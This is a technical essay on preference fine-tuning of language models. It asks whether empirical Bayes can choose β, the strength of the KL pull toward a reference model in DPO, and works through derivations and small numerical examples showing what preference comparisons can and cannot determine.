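# Setting the strength of regularization toward a reference model by empirical Bayes

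## The pull toward a reference model and the idea of learning its strength from data

Developers use preference fine-tuning to adjust a language model toward the answers that people prefer. Before this stage, the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. To preserve that ability, most methods penalize the model as its answers drift from those of the reference model, which is the model before preference fine-tuning. A single number, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Training hardly changes the model if β is too large, while a β that is too small can lead to overoptimization, in which the model's answers score well on the training signal but are worse by better measures of quality.

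Developers have to choose β before training begins. They usually run a sweep, training with several values and keeping the one that evaluates best, which requires a training run for each value. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports such sweeps on Qwen3 models of five sizes, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common fine-tuning method. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting led the worst by about 295 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. The worst settings left the model below its starting checkpoint. The sweep varied the optimizer's learning rate together with β, so the gap reflects both choices. Excluding evaluation, the 18 runs at this size took 1,787 GPU-hours, or about 99 per run, and the 17 runs at 14 billion parameters took 2,809, or about 165 per run. A new dataset can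 also require a new sweep. At the two largest sizes, the setting that performed best on one preference dataset came last of nine on another.

Empirical Bayes is an older statistical method for setting the strength of a penalty. It treats the penalty as a prior belief and picks the strength under which the observed data are most probable. The question here is whether it could replace the sweep used to set β, the strength of the pull toward the reference model.

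### The penalty and the policy it produces

A policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. A language model is a policy in this sense, and the reference policy π_ref is the model before preference fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one has moved from the other:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when π puts probability on answers that are unlikely under π_ref.

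Given a reward r(x, y) that scores answers, fine-tuning looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over answers drawn from π. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the second term. A learned reward is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, so the policy should stay in that region, and the penalty also keeps answers diverse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, press the point about diversity further. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. On their account β sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the reference.

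The problem has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, derives it by dividing the objective by β and collecting terms, which leaves

−KL(π ‖ π*) + log Z(x), with π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero, its minimum, when its two arguments are equal. The optimum is therefore π*, which reweights each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp( r(x, y)/β ).

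To see the effect of β, suppose the reference gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and B earns one more unit of reward than A. At β = 10, the optimal policy gives B with probability 0.11, almost the same as the reference. That probability rises to 0.23 at β = 1 and to 0.86 at β = 0.25, where the policy's divergence from the reference is about 1.6 nats. At β = 0.1, the policy almost always gives B. In general, the policy approaches the reference as β grows without limit and concentrates on the highest-reward answer as β approaches zero, provided the reference gives that answer some probability.

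### From comparisons to the DPO loss

The reward usually has to come from preference data. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and a label saying which answer an annotator preferred. The Bradley–Terry model connects such labels to rewards:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean even odds, a lead of one unit means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two units means 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward for a prompt changes nothing. The classical pipeline fits a reward model to the labels by maximum likelihood, then optimizes the policy against it with reinforcement learning.

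DPO removes the middle step. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for π* for the reward and obtain

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

No one can sum over every possible answer to compute Z(x), but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels from the difference. What remains is a loss on the policy alone. Write y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the other one, and h for the difference between their log-ratios:

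h = log( π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) )

DPO loss = −average of log σ(β h) over the comparisons.

The policy thus doubles as a reward model, with β times its log-ratio to the reference as the reward.

β has a different job in each formula. In the reinforcement-learning objective it is a price, the reward that the policy forfeits for each nat of divergence. The DPO loss contains no separate penalty, and β works there as a conversion rate from log-ratios to rewards. A short calculation from the loss (not a published result) gives a feel for the scale. To predict a preference with 90% confidence the policy needs βh = log 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.1 that requires a margin h of 22 nats, and at β = 0.01 it requires 220. These log-ratios add up over all the tokens of an answer, so such margins are less extreme than they look. Still, the smaller β is, the farther the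 policy has to move to express the same preference.

Lambert considers β easier to tune in DPO than in reinforcement learning, because DPO steps toward the solution for one fixed β on a fixed dataset. The best value still depends on the model and the data, so the natural way to find it is to sweep over several values.

### What the evidence adds to the training loss

Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over a model's unknown parameters w before anyone has seen the data D. Bayes' theorem turns it into the posterior, the distribution afterwards:

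p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

The denominator is the evidence, or marginal likelihood:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the marginal likelihood, or evidence, as the probability of generating the dataset with parameters drawn at random from the prior. If the prior has an adjustable setting, the evidence depends on that setting. Empirical Bayes, also called type-II maximum likelihood, picks the setting that maximizes the evidence.

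Ridge regression shows why this differs from minimizing the training loss. It predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, choosing the weights that minimize half the squared error plus (α/2) times the sum of squared weights. If the noise has unit variance, the penalty is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior centered on zero, and α is the prior's precision (the inverse of its variance).

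Choosing α to minimize the training loss always gives α = 0, because the weights are then free to reach the smallest error available, and a positive α can only raise that minimum. Including the penalty in the loss does not help, because the penalty also vanishes at α = 0. The same argument applies to the KL-regularized objective. A KL divergence is never negative, so maximizing over both β and the policy would give β = 0. Lotfi and colleagues make the general point that a constrained model is a special case of a freer one, so maximizing likelihood gives no reason to select the constraint.

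The evidence can set the strength of the pull from the data. For example, the smallest possible ridge regression has one weight and one measurement of it, equal to 3, with noise of variance one. The figures below are calculated directly from the definitions.

| Prior precision α | Fitted weight | Likelihood at the fit | Posterior width ÷ prior width | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.00 | 0.399 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
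| 0.125 | 2.67 | 0.377 | 0.33 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.130 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

The likelihood at the fit is highest in the top row and decreases down the table, while the evidence peaks at α = 0.125. If the measurement had been 0.8, which is within the noise, the evidence would have kept rising with α, and the best prior would have fixed the weight at zero.

The fourth column explains the peak. When the posterior has a single sharp peak, the evidence is approximately the likelihood at the best fit multiplied by an Occam factor. For a flat prior, MacKay (2003) shows in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* that this factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior, which is the fraction of initially possible parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data. For a Gaussian prior, the factor also includes a term for how far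 the fitted weight lies from the prior's center. Lowering α from 0.125 to 0.0001 improves the fit by about 6% but reduces the ratio of widths from a third to a hundredth. A vague prior spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it assigns little to the one observed.

The effect can be very large even with little data. MacKay compares two explanations of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One adds a fixed whole number at each step, the other applies a cubic formula with fractional coefficients, and both fit perfectly. Under his priors, the evidence is about 0.0001 for the first and about 2.5 × 10⁻¹² for the second. This gives odds of forty million to one in favor of the first, with no explicit preference for simplicity.

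For regularization proper, the classic demonstration comes from MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, a 1992 paper that fits a curve with 60 adjustable weights to noisy points. At α = 6000 the curve is too flat to follow the data, and at a very small α it oscillates to chase the noise. The evidence peaks at α = 2.5, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 5.0. He also chose α by the error on two separate test sets, each more than twice the size of the training data, and these gave more scattered answers. At the peak, α obeys a simple condition:

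1/α = (sum of squared fitted weights) / γ,

where γ counts the parameters that the data determine well. A parameter contributes nearly one to γ if the data fix it much more tightly than the prior does, and nearly zero if the prior does most of the work. Evidence maximization therefore estimates α from how far the well-determined weights have moved from the center of the prior.

When MacKay first met this method, he worried that it amounted to choosing a prior after looking at the data. His answer is that a proper treatment would put a prior on α too and average over all its values. Using the single best α approximates that average well if the evidence has a sharp peak and the conclusions change little near it. Both conditions should be checked in each application.

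A second way of writing the evidence says more about what it rewards. By the chain rule of probability,

log p(D) = Σ_i log p(D_i | D_1, …, D_(i−1)).

The log evidence is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each data point given the points before it, with the first predicted from the prior alone. MacKay uses this decomposition to distinguish the evidence from leave-one-out cross-validation, which in effect averages only the last term over random orderings of the data. Cross-validation therefore measures how well the model predicts after learning from nearly all the data, and leaves out the early predictions that the evidence includes.

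With preference data and a symmetric prior centered on the reference model's parameters, the first of those early terms is a forecast of roughly even odds, because in DPO the reference model's implicit reward is zero for every answer. This is again a deduction from the definitions, and it assumes that log-ratios respond about linearly to small changes in the parameters. The evidence then depends on how quickly the forecasts improve as comparisons accumulate. Lotfi and colleagues caution that this differs from how well the final model will predict new data, and the two can rank settings differently.

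### Why the idea appeals

An evidence-based method would fit the model and the strength of its prior together, by gradient ascent on one objective. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026) note in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* that this takes one training run instead of one for each candidate value, and that no data needs to be held out for validation. When they adapted pretrained image and text classifiers to new tasks, their method took under 3 hours, compared with more than 88 hours for a grid search, and reached comparable accuracy. Because the gradient covers all the settings at once, the same approach could in principle learn a separate strength for each part of a network, which would make a grid too large to search.

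The result is encouraging, but it does not yet show how to set β. The models were classifiers, trained without preference comparisons or a KL penalty. Because the evidence of a large network is infeasible to compute, Harvey and colleagues used the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log evidence. The standard ELBO led to severe underfitting in their setting, so they had to change the objective to give the data more weight.

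### Two priors behind one pull

Using empirical Bayes to set β requires first specifying what the prior is over. The pull toward the reference model has two Bayesian interpretations, which place the prior over different things.

In the first reading, the prior is over answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' theorem, with π_ref(y | x) as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the tuned policy as the posterior. The KL-regularized objective is then, up to scale, an ELBO. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) restates the result and calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. The name is fair because exp(r/β) comes from a score and need not be the probability of any observation. The unknown quantity is the answer, β controls how sharply the reward moves the prior, and Z(x) takes the place of the evidence.

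In the second reading, the prior over the model's weights is a Gaussian centered on the reference model's weights, with precision α. The data are the human comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives their likelihood. This is ridge regression with the weights pulled toward the reference model's weights instead of zero. The evidence is the probability of the observed labels given α, so empirical Bayes applies in its ordinary sense.

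Both readings describe a model held near its starting point, but a claim about one may not hold for the other. β acts on probabilities of answers and α acts on distances between weights, and two weight changes of equal length can alter the answers by very different amounts. The first reading contains β itself, yet Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers "limited guidance" on choosing hyperparameters. The second has a proper evidence to maximize, but maximizing it gives a value for α, and getting from that to a value for β takes a further argument.

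## Why the normalizing constant of the tuned policy cannot set the strength

Empirical Bayes chooses the β that maximizes the evidence. Even if the reference policy is a prior over answers, the constant that normalizes π* cannot serve as the evidence, because no observed data enter the constant. Observed human choices can supply the missing data, but the β they determine does not measure a safe distance from the reference policy.

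### The tuned policy as a posterior over answers

This reading for language models comes from Korbak and colleagues, who turn a reward into a probability with a yes-or-no variable O. O = 1 stands for optimality, and they set its probability for an answer y to exp(r(y)). In their example, r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, π* is then the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive, and the normalizing constant is the probability that a random text from the reference policy is inoffensive. They took this method from control theory, where Levine (2018) uses it in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* to treat choosing actions as inference.

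A probability cannot exceed one, so this construction needs rewards that are never positive. Fan drops that condition and requires only that rewards have an upper bound. Fan calls π* a Gibbs posterior, which is a prior multiplied by an exponentiated score and then normalized. The weaker condition suffices because a factor common to all answers cancels when the posterior is normalized. That factor does not cancel from the constant itself, which for a single prompt is

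Z(β) = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) = E_ref[ exp(r/β) ].

### Adding a constant to the rewards reverses the choice

Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies Z(β) by exp(c/β), which depends on β, but leaves the policy at each β unchanged. The example below, calculated from the definitions rather than taken from a published source, shows how much this matters. The reference policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The fourth column shows the same calculation with 2 subtracted from every reward.

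| β | Probability of the best answer under π* | Z, rewards 0, 1, 2 | Z, rewards −2, −1, 0 | β log Z, rewards 0, 1, 2 | KL(π* ‖ π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.54 | 0.566 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 2.79 | 0.378 | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 13.6 | 0.250 | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 9.7 × 10⁷ | 0.200 | 1.84 | 1.61 |

With the original rewards, Z is larger at β = 0.5 than at β = 1. After the subtraction, Z is larger at β = 1, so the preference between the two values reverses even though both sets of rewards give the same policy at each β.

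The method fails for other rewards too. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that log Z is a convex function of 1/β. It therefore has no interior peak unless it is flat, and the largest Z over any range of β lies at one end of the range. If the best reward is positive, Z grows without limit as β approaches zero. Otherwise, Z never exceeds one and approaches one as β grows without limit. Subtracting 1 from the rewards in the example makes the slope of Z zero near β = 2.2, but that point is a minimum.

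Preference data cannot determine which constant is right, because comparisons depend only on reward differences. A reward model trained on them can therefore include a different arbitrary constant for every prompt. With DPO's implicit reward, Z is also useless for setting β. That reward is β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), and substituting it into the formula for Z gives the sum of π(y) over all answers, which is 1 for every policy and every β.

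### Multiplying by β always leads to β = 0

The obvious correction is to use β log Z(β) instead. Adding c to every reward then adds c to this quantity at every β, so the ranking of β values no longer depends on c.

The corrected quantity is a familiar one. Dymetman shows that β log Z is the highest value that any policy can reach on the KL-regularized objective, E[r] − β KL. Maximizing that objective over β as well as the policy gives β = 0, as noted earlier, and the slope confirms it. Writing μ for the expected reward under π*, Dymetman's identity is

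KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = μ/β − log Z(β).

The derivative of log Z with respect to 1/β is μ, so the derivative of β log Z with respect to β is log Z − μ/β. This equals −KL(π* ‖ π_ref), which is negative whenever the tuned policy differs from the reference model.

In the example, when β is very large, β log Z is close to 0.7, the reference policy's average reward. As β approaches zero, β log Z rises toward 2, the best available reward.

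### Why exp(r/β) does not behave like a likelihood

The evidence had a peak in the ridge regression example because a likelihood spreads a fixed total probability over all the data that could have been observed. The quantity exp(r/β) is a single number for each answer, and there are no other possible observations over which it must add up to a fixed total.

*Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) subtracts the largest reward before exponentiating, so the result never exceeds one and O = 1 and O = 0 have proper probabilities. But the modeler stipulates that O = 1 without observing it, and this stipulated success is most probable when the standard for success is loosest. As β grows without limit, the probability that an answer counts as optimal approaches one for every answer. The fourth column of the table uses this normalization, and its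 values rise toward 1 as β increases. Maximizing this version of the evidence would therefore leave the reference policy unchanged.

Another option is to stop treating exp(r/β) as a probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a formulation in which it is an undirected potential, meaning a relative weight on outcomes. Rewards can then have either sign, and relative weights are enough to define π*. But there is no longer any reason to interpret Z as the probability of data.

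*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) also rejects the posterior. When an agent does not know its environment, each action has some probability of being optimal, and exponentiated reward can be an arbitrarily poor estimate of that probability. Agents that rely on this estimate can do badly when they need to explore extensively. Choosing an answer under a fixed, known reward requires no exploration, so the objection does not affect the formula for π*. But it is a reason not to treat exp(r) as a probability of optimality merely because the algebra permits it.

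Statisticians have met the same failure outside reinforcement learning. Jewson and Rossell (2021), in *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models*, study methods that replace the likelihood with exp(−loss). One example is Tukey's loss, which resembles squared error for small residuals but is flat beyond a cutoff, so that outliers have limited influence. Lowering the cutoff lowers the loss for any data, so maximizing the analogue of the marginal likelihood always sets the cutoff to zero, which means ignoring all the data. Choosing the smoothing width of a kernel density estimate in this way also gives zero.

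Jewson and Rossell's remedy is a criterion that depends only on how the log density changes with the data value, so normalizing constants drop out. It can estimate a likelihood weight, the power to which generalized Bayes raises a likelihood. But the criterion needs observed data to score, and Z(β) contains none.

For some rewards, Z is Bayesian evidence. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Label Priors to Task Evidence*, train a small model to pick the frames of a long video that a larger, frozen model sees before answering a question. The reward for a set of frames is the log probability that the frozen model gives to the known correct answer. At β = 1, Z is the probability of that answer averaged over the prior on frames, which is an ordinary marginal likelihood. If a constant were added to this reward, it would no longer be the log probability of the answer. Using this reward in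 place of the human frame labels alone raised accuracy on one benchmark from 58.5% to 61.5% with eight frames.

Even so, Chang and colleagues add an adjustable β to control the strength of the regularization and stabilize training. When β differs from 1, the likelihood is raised to the power 1/β, and its values no longer sum to one over possible answers. Because the log probabilities are all zero or negative, maximizing Z over β would again send β to infinity, by the argument above. Using a true likelihood fixes β at 1 and does not justify learning another value from Z.

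### Fitting β to human choices

The repair is to supply the missing data. Suppose that people choose among the three answers, that their rewards are known, and that the probability of choosing y is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z(β). This is the formula for π* again, but it now describes observed behavior, and β measures the noise in it. At small β people nearly always choose the best answer, while at large β reward barely affects the choice. (Much of this literature uses β for the inverse, a "rationality coefficient" that is large for consistent choosers. Here a large β always means noisy choices.)

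If the chosen answers have average reward r̄, the average log probability of the choices is, apart from a term that does not involve β,

r̄/β − log Z(β).

The normalizing constant now enters with a minus sign. Adding c to every reward adds c/β to both terms, and the two additions cancel. A smaller β raises the first term if r̄ is positive, but it also raises log Z, so the fit can peak in between. Setting the slope to zero gives the condition

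expected reward under the model = average reward of the observed choices.

Dymetman proves that the distribution satisfying this condition is the member of the family closest in KL divergence to the observed choices. Such a distribution exists if r̄ lies strictly between the lowest and highest rewards, but β is positive and finite only if r̄ also exceeds the average reward under π_ref.

Suppose that 100 choices in the example are split 18, 29 and 53 among the three answers. Their average reward is 1.35, which the model matches at β = 1. The expression above equals 0.24 at β = 2, 0.32 at β = 1 and 0.09 at β = 0.5. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes none of these three values.

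For a comparison between two answers, the starting odds are even and the model becomes Bradley–Terry with the reward difference divided by β. If the better answer has a reward one unit higher, β is 1 when people choose it 73% of the time and 2 when they choose it 62% of the time.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of fit in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They propose a calibration phase in which a person receives a known reward function and gives feedback as if it were their own. They then use the noise level that makes this feedback most probable to infer unknown rewards. In simulated navigation tasks, they used four calibration rewards with five queries each. When the simulated people chose noisily, inferences with the fitted value were much better than those with a default of 1, and close to those with the true value.

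Assuming too little noise did more damage than assuming too much, because a learner that assumes little noise treats each mistaken choice as strong evidence against the true reward. After such a choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as 1/β rises.

This procedure requires a known reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the noise level is otherwise not identifiable, although Ghosal and colleagues suggest averaging over an unknown reward as an alternative.

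### Noisy choices and safe distances

The fitted β describes how people choose in a particular task. Ghosal and colleagues collected demonstrations and comparisons from seven participants, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. The comparisons were easy to make. Fitting the noise level improved what they learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, where participants were already close to optimal. The estimate depends on how hard the feedback is to give, which has no obvious connection to how far a language model should move from its reference.

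Some human errors are systematic. When people read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, most judge "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller", which is impossible because everyone in the first group is also in the second. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use this example to argue against assuming a single noise level. They ask a language model how likely each preference is to reflect a cognitive bias, and assume more noise for the suspect ones. When they trained on data in which biased answers won three comparisons out of four, their models chose unbiased answers more often than models trained without the adjustment. By the matching condition, no positive β could fit such labels given the true rewards, because the chosen answers have a lower average reward than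 answers picked at random from each pair.

Even a perfect estimate of noise would give the right KL penalty only if the aim were to reproduce the distribution of human choices. In the example, β = 1 would then be right, and the policy would give the worst answer 18% of the time because people chose it 18% of the time. Developers usually want a model that makes fewer mistakes than its annotators.

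How far the policy can safely move from the reference model depends on how accurate the learned reward remains on answers unlike those in the training data. More comparisons can make the reward accurate on a wider range of answers without changing how consistent annotators are. If annotators never made a mistake, their fitted β would approach zero. Using it as the weight on the KL penalty would then put all the policy's probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model had learned from only ten comparisons.

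Korbak and colleagues report that annotators agreed 68% of the time in one early project on fine-tuning from human feedback and 72% in another. If errors are independent and all comparisons are equally hard, 68% agreement means that each annotator picks the better answer 80% of the time, which is a usable estimate of noise. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that a policy can exploit its scoring errors. Agreement between annotators on the training comparisons does not measure how common these scoring errors are farther from the reference policy.

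## What comparisons between answers can determine

Fitting β to human choices required a known reward. In preference fine-tuning, the reward must be inferred from the same comparisons. A prior over the model's parameters makes this an ordinary Bayesian problem whose evidence depends on observed labels. Maximizing that evidence gives the typical size of the rewards that the data support, but that size is compatible with every value of β.

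### A prior on how far the parameters move

The tuned model's parameters differ from the reference model's by a vector δ. Under the Gaussian prior with precision α, each entry of δ has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√α. With DPO's implicit reward, comparison i has likelihood σ(βh_i), where h_i is its margin in the DPO loss.

For small displacements the margin is nearly linear in δ:

h_i ≈ φ_iᵀδ, with φ_i = ∇ log π_ref(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_ref(y_l | x).

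Each entry of φ_i is the rate at which one parameter changes the margin. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses the same expansion to study DPO and shows that the expansion's error can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a large enough β. The expansion is exact for some policies, such as the log-linear policies analyzed in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing constant. That constant cancels from the margin, so DPO reduces to estimating the parameters of a logistic regression.

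The next step is a derivation from these definitions, not a published result. Put w = βδ. The likelihood of comparison i becomes σ(φ_iᵀw), which no longer contains β. Since δ has prior variance 1/α, w has prior variance β²/α, and the evidence is

p(D) = ∫ Π_i σ(φ_iᵀw) N(w; 0, (β²/α) I) dw.

Both settings enter only through β²/α. The observed labels are exactly as probable at β = 0.1 and α = 1 as at β = 1 and α = 100, because the ratio is 0.01 in both cases. More data would not help, since the two settings agree on the probability of every possible set of labels. (The integral rarely has a closed form, but Laplace and variational methods can approximate it. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, already put a Laplace posterior on the last layer of a Bradley–Terry reward model, in their case to decide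 which comparisons to collect.)

The policies at the two settings differ a great deal. The best-fitting w is the same, so the implicit rewards are the same, but the displacement δ = w/β is ten times as long at β = 0.1 as at β = 1.

A developer can therefore use the evidence to estimate s = β/√α, the prior standard deviation of w. When φ has length one, s is also the prior standard deviation of the reward difference, in Bradley–Terry units. Getting β from s requires a value for α. Setting α = 1 gives β = s and setting α = 0.01 gives β = s/10, but the labels give no reason to prefer either value. The developer might estimate α from how far parameters moved in earlier fine-tuning runs, but those distances depended on the β used in those runs.

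### Related results on scale

Several papers derive a similar limit in other ways. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, gives the annotators a noise scale c, so that they prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/c). The coefficient in the DPO loss is then the KL weight β divided by c, and the likelihood determines only this quotient. A sweep over the coefficient therefore cannot distinguish noisier annotators from a weaker KL penalty. Adding the parameter prior to Kruzhilov's model gives three unknowns, β, c and α, and the same substitution as before shows that the evidence depends on them only through β²/(c²α).

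*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves the analogous result for a reward model that gives every answer both a mean and a standard deviation. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no preference probability. The paper proposes supplementing the comparisons with labels that record whether an individual answer clears a fixed quality threshold. Two such anchors are enough to identify the means and standard deviations. In a DPO variant with a separate scale for each prompt, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that known margins in fixed reward units can identify the scale. Whether they do depends on which answers annotators compared, and a single comparison between two answers is never enough.

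Anchors of this kind would determine the noise, c, but not β²/α, because knowing the true size of a reward difference does not determine how many nats of divergence it is worth.

### Ten comparisons between two answers

A small example shows what the evidence determines. The reference model gives answers A and B equal probability, n annotators compare them, and k prefer A. Let w be the reward of A minus the reward of B, with prior N(0, s²). The figures in this example come from direct calculation.

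A particular sequence of labels has likelihood L(w) = σ(w)^k σ(−w)^(n−k). Near w = 0,

L(w) ≈ 2⁻ⁿ [ 1 + (k − n/2) w + ½ ( (k − n/2)² − n/4 ) w² ].

Averaging over the prior removes the linear term and replaces w² by s². As s increases from zero, the evidence therefore rises exactly when

(k − n/2)² > n/4.

The right-hand side is the variance of k when every annotator flips a fair coin, so the evidence starts to favor a nonzero reward gap once k is more than one standard deviation from an even split. This is a low threshold, since ten fair coin flips exceed it 34% of the time.

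For n = 10 the threshold is 2.5. The table gives the evidence as a multiple of its value at s = 0.

| s | 6 of 10 prefer A | 8 of 10 prefer A | 10 of 10 prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.59 | 5.6 |
| 1.28 | 0.53 | 2.22 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.60 | 199 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 399 |

When 6 of 10 comparisons favor one answer, the squared deviation is 1 and the evidence decreases as s grows, because the average of L(w) and L(−w) is largest at w = 0 and a wider prior puts more weight away from 0. Empirical Bayes therefore sets s = 0 and leaves the policy at the reference, even though the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward gap is 0.41.

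When annotators prefer A in 8 of 10 comparisons, the evidence peaks at s = 1.28. At the peak, s² equals the posterior average of w², the counterpart of MacKay's condition for α. The best-fitting gap under this prior is 1.03, which gives a 74% chance that an annotator prefers A. Without a prior, the gap is 1.39 and the chance is 80%. The peak is broad, and at s = 3 the evidence is still 72% of its maximum.

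When all 10 of 10 comparisons favor the same answer, the evidence keeps increasing with the prior width s. It approaches 512 times its value at s = 0, and the probability of the sequence approaches ½. An infinitely wide prior amounts to assuming that annotators always agree and are equally likely to choose either answer. Maximizing the evidence therefore gives s = ∞, one of several cases in which the maximum lies at a boundary.

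In the middle case, the fitted gap rounds to 1, so the policy's log-odds for A over B move by 1/β. At β = 1 they move by 1, and the policy gives A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27, a divergence of 0.11 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1 they move by 10, which makes the odds about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never gives B. The divergence is then 0.69 nats, close to the maximum for two answers that are equally likely under the reference. If α is 0.61 in the first case and 0.0061 in the second, s is 1.28 in both and the evidence is identical, even though the policies differ this much.

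When the labels are unanimous, the evidence is maximized at s = ∞, and the strength of the pull toward the reference then depends on which setting the developer holds fixed. If β is fixed, then α = 0, so there is no pull and the log-odds grow without limit. If α is fixed at 1, then β goes to infinity and the pull becomes unlimited. The fitted shift in log-odds falls from 1.63 at β = 1 to 0.52 at β = 10 and 0.09 at β = 100, so the policy returns to the reference as β grows.

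One experiment on real models fits the version with α fixed, but only in the direction of the effect. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on dialogue data in which the two answers were close in quality, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut its win rate from 42% to 33%. When they made the pairs easier to tell apart by replacing the rejected answers with those of a small fine-tuned model, a larger β helped. Predictable labels favor a large s, which means a large β when α is fixed. But Wu and colleagues judged β by win rate and trained without an explicit prior, and their comparison doesn't provide a value for α.

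### Where the information about scale comes from

Ten labels on one pair of answers is unusual, and many preference datasets have only one per pair. If each pair has its own reward gap w, drawn independently from the prior N(0, s²), then such a dataset carries no information about s, however many pairs it contains. By symmetry, the average of σ(w) is ½ for every s, so the evidence for n pairs is always 2⁻ⁿ.

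A language model escapes this because its comparisons share parameters. Applying the expansion around s = 0 to the general model shows that the evidence initially rises when

Σ_{i≠j} φ_iᵀφ_j > 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different comparisons. (In the two-answer example, this reduces to the condition on k.) A positive product φ_iᵀφ_j means that a small parameter change in the direction favored by one label also improves the prediction of another. The evidence thus moves away from the reference when, on balance, the labels reinforce each other through the model. What it measures is agreement among the labels as the reference model's gradients group them. A change of architecture, or of which layers are trained, can alter the estimate of s with the same labels.

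### Unrestricted policies and curved ones

The substitution w = βδ relied on a linear margin, but dropping that assumption need not make β identifiable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, if a policy can take any distribution over answers, its implicit reward can match every reward function up to a constant for each prompt. The proof works for any positive β. Changing β changes which policy corresponds to a given reward but not the set of available rewards, so the best attainable fit to the comparisons is the same at every β. If the prior is on the rewards themselves, the evidence does not depend on β.

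Normalization does not let comparisons determine β either. A policy's probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the constant for each prompt at a value that depends on β, but comparisons carry no information about that constant.

Curvature does make a difference. In a real network the margin has higher-order terms, and if H is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, then substituting δ = w/β gives

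βh = φᵀw + wᵀHw/(2β) + …

With w held fixed, a smaller β gives a longer displacement and a larger correction. For example, if h = δ + 0.05δ² in a one-parameter model and w = 1, the correction to the reward is 0.05 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 0.1. Because of the correction, two settings with the same β²/α no longer have the same evidence, and the data could in principle favor one of them. They would favor the β at which the network's curvature better predicts the labels, but there is no obvious reason why that β should give a sensible distance from the reference.

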